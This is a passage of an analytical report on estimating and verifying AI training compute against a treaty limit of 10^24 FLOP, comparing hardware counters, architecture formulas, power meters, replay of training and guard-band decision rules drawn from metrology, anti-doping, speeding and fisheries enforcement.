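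The counters have small errors of their own. Each reading of the clock speed is a momentary sample, but when Pedersen and colleagues took one every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, the noise was at most about a fifth of a percentage point. Padding is a larger source of error. Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size tiles and fill any gaps at the edges with zeros, and the counters include the arithmetic on those zeros. For large matrices whose sizes suit the tiles, this adds 2 to 3 per cent to the count on average. For other large matrices it adds about 5 per cent, and occasionally as much as 12.

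It is risky for an analyst without counters to borrow a utilisation figure from a similar run. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five language models trained on the same four H100s. Utilisation was 12.4 per cent for the smallest, about 51 per cent for two of the middle-sized ones and 41.8 per cent for the largest. Even a trivial mistake can greatly reduce utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 256 chips in which someone had left a debugging option switched on, and utilisation rose to two and a half times its previous level when the team removed it. A rival who knew only the chips and dates would have had no reason to suspect that utilisation was so low.

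### Parameters and tokens

The developer knows the number of active parameters and training tokens almost exactly, so the main risk is that others misread them. If the example run's "20 billion parameters" and "7 trillion tokens" were rounded to the nearest billion and trillion, the total could be from 7.6 × 10^23 to 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A treaty can remove this error by requiring unrounded figures.

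The formula itself can also be wrong for a particular model. The short formula was only about 6 per cent too low for Llama 3.1 405B, but that model has a conventional design. Pedersen and colleagues found much larger errors in newer designs, even though the developers used Megatron-LM, a widely used training program.

One team was training a mixture-of-experts model on 288 chips. The model compressed the data for each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the software calculated the experts' work as if they received all 2,048. It therefore overstated the number of operations by a factor of about three and reported a utilisation of 54 per cent, while the counters showed 26. Correcting the formula lowered the software's figure to 18 per cent. In another case, the software treated every layer of a mixed design as an ordinary transformer layer and reported a utilisation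 of 25 per cent, while the counters showed 16.

Nobody in these cases had a treaty to evade, and Pedersen and colleagues traced the large discrepancies they investigated to the formulas rather than the counters. This weakens the usual argument for the architecture-based method, which the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI often prefer. Epoch AI prefers it because hardware-based estimates typically need more assumptions. That is reasonable for a familiar design, but a new design needs a new formula, and an honest developer who gets it wrong could declare three times the real total.

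### How far the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.68. For the example run, a factor of 1.4 would mean 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by one method and 1.18 × 10^24 by the other.

Some of the 23 pairs of estimates must have differed by much more than the average. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two. But their later calculations imply that the factor is the higher estimate divided by the lower, so it can't be less than 1. If it also never exceeded 2, an average of 1.4 would allow a standard deviation of no more than about 0.5. The reported standard deviation is larger, so at least one pair must have differed by more than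 a factor of two.

The two sets of estimates correlate strongly, with an R² of 0.897, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But this is weak evidence of accuracy near a limit. AI models differ in compute by many orders of magnitude, so two methods can rank them in nearly the same order while disagreeing by half about each model's compute.

Public evidence of this kind is scarce because few developers publish their utilisation. Epoch AI's analysis of why training compute has grown had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. Outsiders' estimates of compute are even less precise. Entries labelled "Confident" in *Data on AI Models* are accurate only to within a factor of three, according to Epoch AI. For a run of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, that is a range of 2.8 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24.

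Pedersen and colleagues provide a much larger and more recent comparison, using 608 training jobs that a company's internal research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. They compared the utilisation that the training software calculated with what the counters measured. The averages were almost identical, at 25.1 and 25.0 per cent. But for individual jobs, the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, a quarter of the typical utilisation.

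The differences were smaller for large jobs, averaging below five points in every group with 768 chips or more. The example run used 1,024 chips, and for the 49 jobs of that size the difference averaged 4.1 points. An error of 4.1 points either way would put the example run between 7.5 × 10^23 and 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still legal. However, about a fifth of all 608 jobs differed by more than ten points, and an upward error of that size would put the run over the limit.

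These jobs all came from one research group that used one training program on one kind of chip, so the differences across a whole industry could be larger. Some of the disagreement also comes from different counting rules rather than error. In a separate case, the software reported 26 per cent for a run while the counters showed 34 per cent, because the software left out recomputed activations. The reported figure rose to 33 per cent once the team included them, and which of the two reported figures is right depends on whether the rule counts recomputation.

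### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Random errors are as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, so several of them partly cancel. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, combines errors using the standard formula for quantities that are multiplied together: the square root of the sum of the squared percentage errors.

Suppose an inspector's figures for the example run could each be wrong, independently, by 1 per cent for the number of chips, 5 per cent for the time, 8 per cent for the peak speed and 10 per cent for the utilisation. The combined error is about 14 per cent, which is less than the 24 per cent sum of the individual errors. An estimate that was 14 per cent too high would be 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just inside the limit. If all four figures were too high by the full amount, the estimate would be 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit.

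Random errors also shrink when readings are averaged over time. Pedersen and colleagues followed a model in training on 6,144 chips for 711 hours. The correlation between the counters and the software's figures was 0.72 from moment to moment, but it rose to 0.98 when they averaged both over each of the training run's 174 jobs. Noisy readings should therefore add little error to the estimate for a run that lasts weeks.

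Biases do not shrink in this way. If an inspector uses the wrong peak speed, or a formula that omits part of the model, the estimate is as wrong after a month as after an hour. The two averages for the 608 jobs agreed almost perfectly because overestimates for some jobs offset underestimates for others, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate for a single disputed run is accurate. A developer's two estimates can also share a bias, because the usual utilisation figure depends on the architecture-based formula.

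### Averaging the two estimates

Erben and colleagues would compare the average of a developer's two estimates with the threshold, but they do not settle on one kind of average. Their annex recommends the harmonic mean, while their main text recommends the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. If the example run's two estimates were 8.4 × 10^23 and 11.76 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of 1.4 apart, the possible averages would be:

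- harmonic mean: 9.80 × 10^23;
- geometric mean: 9.94 × 10^23;
- arithmetic mean (the ordinary average): 10.08 × 10^23.

The run is legal under either of the study's recommendations and illegal under the ordinary average. The geometric mean treats the two estimates symmetrically when they differ by a ratio, which is reasonable if both are noisy measurements of the same quantity. However, a gap of this size can arise without any error. Full recomputation and 5 per cent of padding would together raise the chips' arithmetic from 8.4 × 10^23 to 11.76 × 10^23. The geometric mean would then be wrong under either counting rule. The European convention excludes recomputation, so the lower figure would be close to the truth, while the higher one would be right if the treaty counted every operation the chips performed.

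Averaging also gives developers some control over the result. If the hardware-based estimate were 1.1 × 10^24, an architecture-based estimate below 9.1 × 10^23 would bring the geometric mean under the limit, and a developer might get one that low just by leaving out attention. Once the parties have explained the gap between the two estimates, it would be better to use whichever one fits the counting rule.

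Erben and colleagues derive their 20 per cent cut-off for minor techniques from the same calculation. When two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, each is within a factor of about 1.18 of their geometric mean. They treat this 18 per cent as the remaining error, round it up to 20, and conclude that techniques with a smaller effect can't be distinguished from the error.

This reasoning has two problems. The midpoint of two estimates is always closer to each of them than they are to each other, even when both are badly wrong, so the 18 per cent doesn't measure the distance from the truth. Leaving out real computation also always lowers the total, whereas measurement noise can raise or lower it. A developer could leave out a fifth of the compute from a run of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP and report 8.4 × 10^23. Under the Frontier Model Forum's 5 per cent cut-off, a run reported at 8.4 × 10^23 would have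 used at most about 8.8 × 10^23.

Erben and colleagues defend their cut-off by arguing that compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so overestimating a run of 2 × 10^25 as 4 × 10^25 matters little. This argument is fair when crossing the threshold triggers a reporting duty, but not when it triggers a ban.

### The European accuracy requirement

Casper and colleagues would let developers use reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, if they justify each one. They also suggest that regulators publish the error margins they will tolerate. The European Commission has done so, and lets a provider use any method if, in the provider's "best judgement", the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. The provider must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission explains that precise figures may be hard to obtain, for example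 when a provider makes the estimate before training has finished.

A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore meet the requirement even if the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The true total could exceed that threshold for any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24. For the example run, a 30 per cent margin around 8.4 × 10^23 extends from 5.9 × 10^23 to 1.09 × 10^24, so the declaration would be accurate enough by European standards but would not establish whether the run was legal.

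A margin of 30 per cent is sensible for a forecast, but it seems too wide for a finished run. Llama's detailed count and the large jobs at Nvidia suggest that a developer with good records and a familiar design can often estimate its compute to within about 10 per cent. A treaty could allow the wider margin in the declaration before training and the narrower one afterwards.

It should also forbid developers from assuming a utilisation figure when they could measure one. The Commission's guidelines include two worked examples that assume 50 per cent. An estimate made this way meets the 30 per cent requirement only if the real utilisation was between 35 and 65 per cent, and the average for the 608 jobs at Nvidia was 25 per cent. In one of its examples, the CommissionBases its estimate of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a billion-parameter model on 370,000 chip-hours. By the architecture-based formula,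 that would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the guidelines. The assumed utilisation was probably too high, or the chip-hours included other work.

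## What evidence could another state use to check the count?

Suppose the developer of the example run declares 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training, and a rival government estimates 1.2 × 10^24. Both accept that 1,024 H100s ran for 24 days, so they disagree only about utilisation. The developer says it was 40 per cent, and the rival's estimate implies 57 per cent. Counters inside the chips are probably the best measurement available, but the rival has little reason to trust readings from machines the developer controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that the tamper-resistant systems needed to make such readings trustworthy do not exist yet. The rival would therefore have to rely on other evidence.

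### Chip-hours

The example run took about 590,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, the cluster could have done at most 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. That maximum is more than twice the limit of 10^24, so chip-hours alone cannot show that the run stayed under the limit. They could do so only for a run of less than about 280,000 chip-hours, or 11 days on this cluster. If the developer might have used 8-bit arithmetic, the maximum doubles and the cutoff falls to less than six days.

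The true count can be far below the ceiling. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that the company Gensyn trained on 48 H100s for 27.8 days. The ceiling for that run is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, eleven times the MIRI draft's declaration threshold. But utilisation was only about 5 per cent, so the chips did roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which would not need to be declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent.

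Baker and colleagues suggest a tighter test, in which inspectors assume the developer used its chips efficiently. At a utilisation of 50 per cent, 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP should have taken about 470,000 chip-hours. The example run took 120,000 chip-hours more, enough for another 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which would put the total just over the limit. An honest developer with inefficient software would therefore come under suspicion. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors help developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. That might work before a run, but it cannot help a developer whose run has already finished.

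Counting chip-hours is fairly practical and reveals little beyond the size of the cluster and the dates it was used. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters for each server, backed by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. The draft by Scher and colleagues would already require states to locate existing chips and track new ones, so inspectors should know how many there are.

### Provider records and staff

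Developers often rent chips from cloud companies, which usually bill by the chip-hour, so the provider's records can be used to check the developer's. Erben and colleagues think that cooperation from providers could help verify rough hardware-based estimates without exposing the model's design. Gensyn, for example, rented chips from Google for a run that lasted 29.5 days, including time lost to failures and engineering problems. A bill for the whole period would therefore overstate the active training time by about 6 per cent.

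Another state could check the count against a cloud provider's billing records, which already exist. These records don't show utilisation, so the count would still be uncertain. They are also less useful when the developer owns its data centre, and a rival state may not trust a provider from the developer's own country.

Employees may know details of a training run that billing records don't show. Baker and colleagues think states could start using interviews and whistleblower programmes with less preparation than any other kind of evidence. An inspector could privately ask an engineer whether the declared model size and number of tokens match what the engineer remembers. The answer could expose a false declaration, and the parties could agree on the questions in advance so that the answers reveal little else. How well this works depends on how many people know the true figures and whether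 they are willing to talk.

### Power

An electricity meter outside the chips does not depend on the developer's software. For ordinary training, power is a reasonable guide to utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* covers almost 3,000 short training runs on six kinds of chip and finds that power rises linearly with utilisation. One fitted line for each kind of chip predicted power with an average error of about 10 per cent. Fitting separate lines for each number format and batch size (the number of texts processed together) reduced the error to about 1 per cent.

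An inspector would have to estimate utilisation from power. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts. If the example run's chips behaved the same way and drew 300 watts each, a 10 per cent error in the power figure would be 30 watts, or about seven points of utilisation, so a run of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP could look like one of 9.8 × 10^23. With a 1 per cent error, it would look like 8.5 × 10^23 at most. That smaller error would allow the inspector to settle the dispute, but only if they knew the number format and batch size and were sure that the developer had declared everything the chips were doing.

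Without that assurance, power is much weaker evidence. Kimpson and colleagues found that a single operation on an A100 could take anywhere from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules of energy, depending mainly on the number format and also on the numbers being multiplied. Even among 16-bit operations, the cost varied by a factor of two. They then worked out how much undeclared computation a power record might fail to rule out, as a share of what the chip could have done at peak speed in the declared format. The worst case was between 0.41 and 1.16. (It can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use a faster format.)

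Applying their upper bounds to the example run gives a rough idea of what a power record could establish:

| What inspectors know besides power | Undeclared work not ruled out, as a share of capacity | Highest possible total for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Also its energy cost, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
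| Also that any hidden work resembles ordinary AI computation, and that the chips were never fully idle | 0.059 | 9.6 × 10^23 |

Only the result in the last row clears the developer, and it depends on assumptions that a suspicious rival might well reject. Inspectors cannot yet obtain even the second row's result, because they have no deployable way to establish the chips' clock speed independently. Without the clock speed, re-running the work would leave the figure near 1. The measurements also come from individual A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend them to a whole data centre.

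Power readings are better evidence of when a cluster was training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method on simulated readings from a whole-facility meter. The method identified at least 96 per cent of five-minute periods of openly conducted training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the other periods. The paper also cites measured accuracies of 97 and 98 per cent for methods that use readings from individual chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a prototype that monitored only one chip, comparing its electric current with recordings of the work its operator had declared. The prototype flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second periods that contained undeclared training, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

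These accuracies are for detecting training, which doesn't directly give the number of operations but can lower the upper limit on it. If a meter showed that the example run's cluster was training on only 20 of the 24 days, its maximum would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to about 1.75 × 10^24 FLOP.

A facility's power record probably reveals little about a model's design, but more detailed physical measurements can reveal a good deal. Researchers have worked out model architectures from a chip's magnetic emissions, so a developer would want to approve the sensors before anyone installed them.

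### Network traffic

Inspectors could also record the data that moves through a cluster. Baker and colleagues describe devices that log a random sample of the traffic between servers. Inspectors could compare this sample with the traffic they would expect from the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the boundary of the data centre that would hash everything going in or out and record the time. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically reconstruct the original data. If a dispute arose, the developer would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded fingerprints.

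Until then, the fingerprints would disclose very little. They could also help with synthetic data, since a large dataset arriving over the network would leave a record. But network traffic doesn't measure computation, since two runs can exchange similar amounts of data while performing very different numbers of operations. The fingerprinting device is still a schematic design, and Baker and colleagues list suitable network taps among the equipment still to be developed or identified.

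### Total use and its purpose

Even a perfect meter would not settle the whole dispute, because chips do the same kind of arithmetic for new training, recomputation and steps that the developer later discards. Suppose everyone accepted that the example run's chips had performed 1.12 × 10^24 operations. The run could still be legal if a quarter of those operations were recomputed activations and the treaty excluded them.

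An architecture-based count can assign each operation to a purpose, but it requires knowing the model's design and dataset size, which developers often treat as trade secrets. Hardware measurements cannot separate jobs that share a chip, so a developer would have to run any exempt work on separate machines, which could slow training. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exempt particular techniques from the count. This is a good reason for a treaty to have few exemptions, since each one gives the developer an explanation that an outsider cannot check from the hardware alone.

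### Replaying parts of the run

The most direct way to check an architecture-based count is to repeat some of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts this idea from "proof of learning", a method for proving who trained a model. The developer keeps its checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. An inspector loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and checks whether the weights match. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats only a sample.

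An inspector who replays a training step learns the model's real architecture and the number of tokens processed, without having to estimate utilisation. If each step of the example run used 10 million tokens, one step would take 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP and 700,000 steps would take 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Eight H100s could repeat one step in about six minutes at 40 per cent utilisation.

The sample has to be random, and the developer must not be able to change its records after learning which parts the inspector will check. *SciCheck* (2026) handles this by having the developer publish a hash of the checkpoints before anyone draws the sample. Replay is much better at exposing a large misstatement than a small one. Suppose the example run consisted of 1,000 segments and an inspector replayed 50. The sample would include at least one false segment about 93 per cent of the time if 50 were false, but only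 40 per cent of the time if ten were.

Replaying a training segment may not reproduce the recorded weights exactly, even if the record is accurate. Computers round most results, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so small discrepancies build up. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) allows for this by accepting a segment if the discrepancy is small compared with how far the weights moved. States could still disagree about how small it must be.

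*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), a later paper, removes the discrepancy by having the developer record which way it rounded certain results so that the auditor can do the same. If their final hashes still differ, the two sides compare the midpoint of the run, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on until they find the step where the difference began. They can then show that step to a third party, which is what an arbitration council would need. The method worked for models of up to 117 million parameters.

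Gensyn's Open-1B has 1.6 billion parameters, and anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on ordinary hardware and get identical results. Two parties could use the halving method to find a disputed step in at most 17 comparisons. However, exact reproducibility made training about five times slower than with optimised software. At that rate, the example run would take 120 days instead of 24, and its chip-hour ceiling would rise to about 10^25 FLOP. The developer's declared work would be easier to verify, but the developer would have far more chip capacity to account for.

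Replay establishes only a minimum for the compute used, because it can show that the declared training took place but not that the developer did nothing else. For example, a replay won't reveal an abandoned branch that the developer left out of its records. Inspectors would still need evidence from the hardware to put an upper limit on how much undeclared work the chips could have done.

Replay is also the most intrusive kind of evidence. Gensyn avoided the problem by publishing its data, code and checkpoints, but few leading developers would do that, let alone for a rival state. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers, and the developer would control what information left the building. Nobody has yet built such a cluster for treaty inspections, so replay works for small, open models but not for confidential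 ones.

Baker and colleagues would combine replay with power or network measurements, so that each covers what the other misses. But they designed this system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from noise. At 40 per cent utilisation, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months. A system that could reliably detect a secret project of that size might still fail to distinguish a run of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from one of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

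### Inferring compute from performance

A rival state that cannot inspect the cluster could test the finished model and estimate how much compute its training would have needed. A rival with access to the model can do this today without learning how the developer trained it, but the estimate is very imprecise.

Test scores depend on the quality of the training method as well as the amount of computation. Suppose the example run's model matched a year-old model that took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the same score would now need only 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the match would not give the rival proof of a violation. Distillation from a stronger model could make the comparison even more misleading.

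Some tests barely reflect large differences in training. Donaghy and colleagues compare Open-1B with OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size trained on ten times as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, OLMo scored 67.5 per cent and Open-1B 48.6. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OLMo scored 26.9 and Open-1B 25.9, both close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

An analyst could instead measure the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text. Loss usually falls smoothly but very slowly with more training. On the curve that Donaghy and colleagues fitted to Open-1B, loss is proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power of −0.05. If the example run's model followed the same curve, measuring its loss 1 per cent too low would raise the estimate of its training data by about 22 per cent. That error alone would raise the compute estimate from 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP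 to 1.03 × 10^24.

The number format can matter much more than that. When Gensyn trained the same architecture in 16-bit arithmetic, the final loss differed by about 0.2 from the 8-bit model's, which was roughly 2.6. On the fitted curve, that gap corresponds to a four- or fivefold difference in training data, although both runs used the same data.

A model's performance can help inspectors check a developer's records. Baker and colleagues suggest testing whether a run's successive checkpoints improve as known trends predict. A sudden jump could give inspectors a reason to replay that part of the run, but the trends are too imprecise to establish the run's total compute.

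## How much tolerance should a numerical limit allow?

The developer estimates that the example run used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the rival estimates 1.2 × 10^24. Either estimate could be wrong, so to judge whether the run broke a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the parties need a decision rule, which specifies what to conclude from an uncertain measurement. Factories, laboratories and traffic police already have standard ways of handling this problem.

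### Deciding at, above or below the limit

OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology and several other measurement bodies, describes three ways to judge a reading against a maximum:

- simple acceptance passes any reading up to the limit and fails any reading above it;
- guarded rejection fails only readings so far above the limit that the true value is very probably above it too;
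- guarded acceptance passes only readings so far below the limit that the true value is very probably below it too.

A guard band is the gap between the limit and the reading at which the decision changes. It can protect the accused (guarded rejection) or everyone else (guarded acceptance). Simple acceptance uses no guard band, so the two sides share the risk of a mistake, which reaches about 50 per cent for a reading right at the limit. OIML notes that people who use simple acceptance usually also require the measurement to be accurate enough for its purpose. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), British guidance for laboratories, explains why a simple acceptance criterion can't be a valid decision rule on its own.

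The OIML guide works out a guard band for a police radar whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 per cent of the reading. The police want to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h before they issue a ticket. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the reading has to be 3.09 standard deviations above the limit:

100 ÷ (1 − 3.09 × 0.02) ≈ 107 km/h

The same formula works for compute. Suppose an inspector's errors have a standard deviation of 15 per cent of the reading, close to the combined error of 14 per cent in the earlier example. The engineering standard ISO 14253-1, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), asks for 95 per cent confidence by default, or about 1.65 standard deviations. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, that gives two thresholds:

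- a reading shows a violation only above 10^24 ÷ (1 − 1.65 × 0.15), or about 1.33 × 10^24;
- a reading shows compliance only below 10^24 ÷ (1 + 1.65 × 0.15), or about 0.80 × 10^24.

A treaty could make 10^24 a safe harbour, so that any run with a reading below it counts as legal. The range from 10^24 to 1.33 × 10^24 would be an enforcement tolerance, where a reading alone would not lead to a penalty.

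The choice of rule greatly affects runs near the limit. The table compares a legal run of 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP with an illegal one of 1.2 × 10^24, assuming readings scatter by 15 per cent around the true total.

| Rule | Highest reading that passes | Chance that the legal run fails | Chance that the illegal run passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 1.00 × 10^24 | 36% | 13% |
| Guarded rejection | 1.33 × 10^24 | 0.4% | 76% |
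| Guarded acceptance | 0.80 × 10^24 | 85% | 1.4% |

Under simple acceptance, more than a third of developers who stopped 5 per cent short of the limit would be accused of exceeding it. That seems far too many when the penalty could be sanctions or even an attack. But under guarded rejection, three quarters of runs 20 per cent over the limit would go unpunished.

OIML points out that wrong decisions are rare when few tested items are near the limit. A ban would lead developers to train models close to the limit, so many training runs could fall in the range where mistakes are most likely.

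### Readings in between

Both figures for the example run lie between 0.80 × 10^24 and 1.33 × 10^24, in what ISO 14253-1 calls the uncertainty zone. The standard counts uncertainty against whichever party is using the measurement to prove something. A supplier who wants to show that a part meets its specification needs a reading safely inside the limit, and a customer who wants to send the part back needs one safely outside. By this principle, the developer hasn't proved that the example run was legal, and the rival hasn't proved that it was illegal.

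The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a reseller may be unable to prove to its customer that a part is good or to its supplier that the part is bad. A government could easily end up in the same position, unable to convince its rival that a company's training run was legal or its own courts that the company had broken the law.

One solution is to use different rules before and after a run. Before approving a run, officials should require the developer to show that the planned total is safely below the limit. If the developer's estimates have a standard deviation of 15 per cent, the example run would have to use about 5 per cent less training data to qualify. This burden is small and involves no accusation against the developer. After the run, a state that alleges a violation should have to prove it, because a false accusation could do great harm. A developer who kept to an approved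 plan below 0.80 × 10^24 would also be very unlikely to produce a reading above 1.33 × 10^24.

A reading in the uncertainty zone should also lead to further measurement. The OIML guide describes a test for nandrolone, a steroid that European farmers may not use to make animals grow faster but some animals produce naturally. The legal threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and the laboratory adds a guard band of 0.37. A sample above 2.37 counts only as suspect and gets a confirmatory test.

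A second measurement can be very useful if its errors are independent of those in the first. Averaging two such readings, each with a standard deviation of 15 per cent, reduces the standard deviation to about 10.6 per cent. The safe harbour then rises to 8.5 × 10^23, so the example run would qualify if the two readings averaged 8.4 × 10^23. Averaging would not remove any bias that both readings shared.

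The parties could also disagree about the size of the error itself, since it determines both thresholds:

| Standard deviation of the reading | Compliance shown below | Violation shown above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.92 × 10^24 | 1.09 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 0.86 × 10^24 | 1.20 × 10^24 |
| 15% | 0.80 × 10^24 | 1.33 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 0.67 × 10^24 | 1.97 × 10^24 |

A rival could treat a reading of 1.2 × 10^24 as proof of a violation if it claimed its estimate was accurate to 5 per cent, but not if it claimed 15 per cent. A treaty should therefore set the margin of error for each measurement method in advance, preferably by testing the method on runs whose totals everyone already knows.

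The laboratory in the nandrolone example similarly measured ten samples to which it had added a known amount of the steroid, and found a standard deviation of 0.20. Because ten samples give only a rough estimate of the error, it used a guard band of 1.83 standard deviations instead of 1.65. If inspectors tested a method on ten known runs and found a standard deviation of 15 per cent, the same adjustment would raise the violation threshold from 1.33 × 10^24 to 1.38 × 10^24.

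Once the parties have fixed these figures, better measurement helps any party that needs to prove a claim. The developer of the example run would qualify for the safe harbour if the standard deviation fell below about 11.5 per cent, so it has a reason to let inspectors install counters. The rival also has a reason to want counters, because with a 5 per cent error it could prove an excess of 9 per cent.

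### Tolerances in sport, traffic and fishing

Some existing tolerances are meant to cover only measurement error, while others also reflect a choice not to punish small violations.

Anti-doping rules are close to the first kind. Some substances are banned only above a certain concentration. According to *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012), laboratories accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) must judge these substances by decision limits, which take measurement uncertainty into account. WADA sets the limits in a public technical document, so they do not depend on a laboratory's estimate of its own accuracy. ONAD Monaco's *WADA publishes four 2022 technical documents for laboratories* describes the 2022 version, which covers threshold substances that come from outside the body. German Sport University Cologne's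 *Decision limits for doping substances* lists that version with a date of 1 January 2026.

British speed enforcement allows for measurement error and adds a good deal of leniency. *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences (2025)* (Hatton, 2025) sets out the national police chiefs' thresholds, which are public. An approved speed camera may overstate a car's speed by at most 2 mph, or by 3 per cent at speeds above 66 mph. In a 30 mph zone, an allowance for error alone would end at 32 mph, about 7 per cent above the limit. But the guidance normally recommends a speed awareness course or a fine only from 35 mph, about 17 per cent above the limit, and a court summons from 50 mph.

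The thresholds don't make it legal to drive at 34 mph. Police may still prosecute, depending on the circumstances. PSNI's *Speed enforcement policy* (2025), a reply from the Northern Irish police to a freedom of information request, confirms that the force follows the guidance in this way. Police allow some leeway partly for practical reasons. Bangham, in *Road enforcement must be proportionate but the limit is the limit*, a police chief's defence of stricter enforcement, concedes that taking drivers to court for going 1 mph over the limit would be neither proportionate nor achievable. The practical reason is much weaker for a compute treaty, because there would be far fewer large training runs than speeding drivers, and officials could look at each one.

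The European Union's tolerance for fishing logbooks applies to estimated catches and does not raise the catch quota. Under the fisheries control regulation, a captain must record the estimated weight of each species on board. The estimate may differ from the landed weight by up to 10 per cent, or 20 per cent for a species if the vessel holds 100 kilograms or less of it. If a captain records 10 tonnes of cod and lands 10.9, the logbook is within the tolerance, but all 10.9 tonnes count towards the country's quota. Governments that report catches from estimates must later correct them using the landing records.

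For declarations made before or during a run, the best model seems to be one that lets a developer be wrong by a stated percentage without penalty, as the European Commission already does with its 30 per cent margin for compute reports. The final measured total would still decide whether the run was legal, so the developer could not use the tolerance as extra compute.

The EU has had trouble setting the right margin. Vessels that catch small fish in bulk, such as mackerel, often land them unsorted, which makes it hard to estimate the weight of each species. Denmark complained that fishers could not reasonably comply with the rules for such catches. In April 2024, Latvia and several other countries raised similar problems at a meeting of fisheries ministers, according to Agence Europe's *Several EU Member States are reporting problems complying with margin of tolerance*. When a tolerance is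 smaller than the errors honest people ordinarily make, many of them will break the rule. A 5 per cent tolerance for compute could have the same effect, since Pedersen and colleagues found that two ways of measuring utilisation often disagreed by more than that.

The EU allows fishing vessels a wider margin of error if they land their catch at ports with better weighing controls. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1474* (2024) sets the conditions. Suppose a vessel has 100 tonnes of unsorted fish, including 20 tonnes of mackerel. The ordinary margin for the mackerel is 2 tonnes. At an approved port, it rises to 10 per cent of the whole catch, or 10 tonnes. To qualify, an EU port normally needs video monitoring and approved scales, and officials, accredited independent weighers or other authorised people must oversee the weighing. The Commission requires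 these safeguards because it considers the wider margin a significant risk to accurate reporting.

A treaty could make the same exchange by accepting rougher forecasts from developers who let inspectors measure the finished run directly. This works only if the final measurement is reliable, and in fishing it often isn't. A European Commission report covering 2020 to 2024 found significant shortcomings in how several countries weighed and registered catches.

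### When the tolerance becomes the limit

The main objection to publishing a tolerance is that people will treat it as the real limit. British police have seen this happen with speed limits. Hatton acknowledges that publishing the enforcement thresholds has created a "pseudo speed limit", because many drivers know they are unlikely to face action below 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Bangham also says the public has come to expect the leeway.

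Economists have found similar behaviour in tax records. In a study published in 2013, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem examined income tax in Pakistan, where earning more than certain amounts raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Taxpayers clustered just below those amounts, but most people just above them, who could have taken home more by earning less, didn't adjust. AI developers would probably respond more strongly, because there are few of them, the stakes are high, and they can stop a run at any step.

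Nobody outside the companies can tell whether developers' training runs already cluster just below existing AI thresholds. Even Epoch AI's better estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three, so if a dozen models were each trained with 95 per cent of a threshold's compute, the public data would show some above the threshold and some below it.

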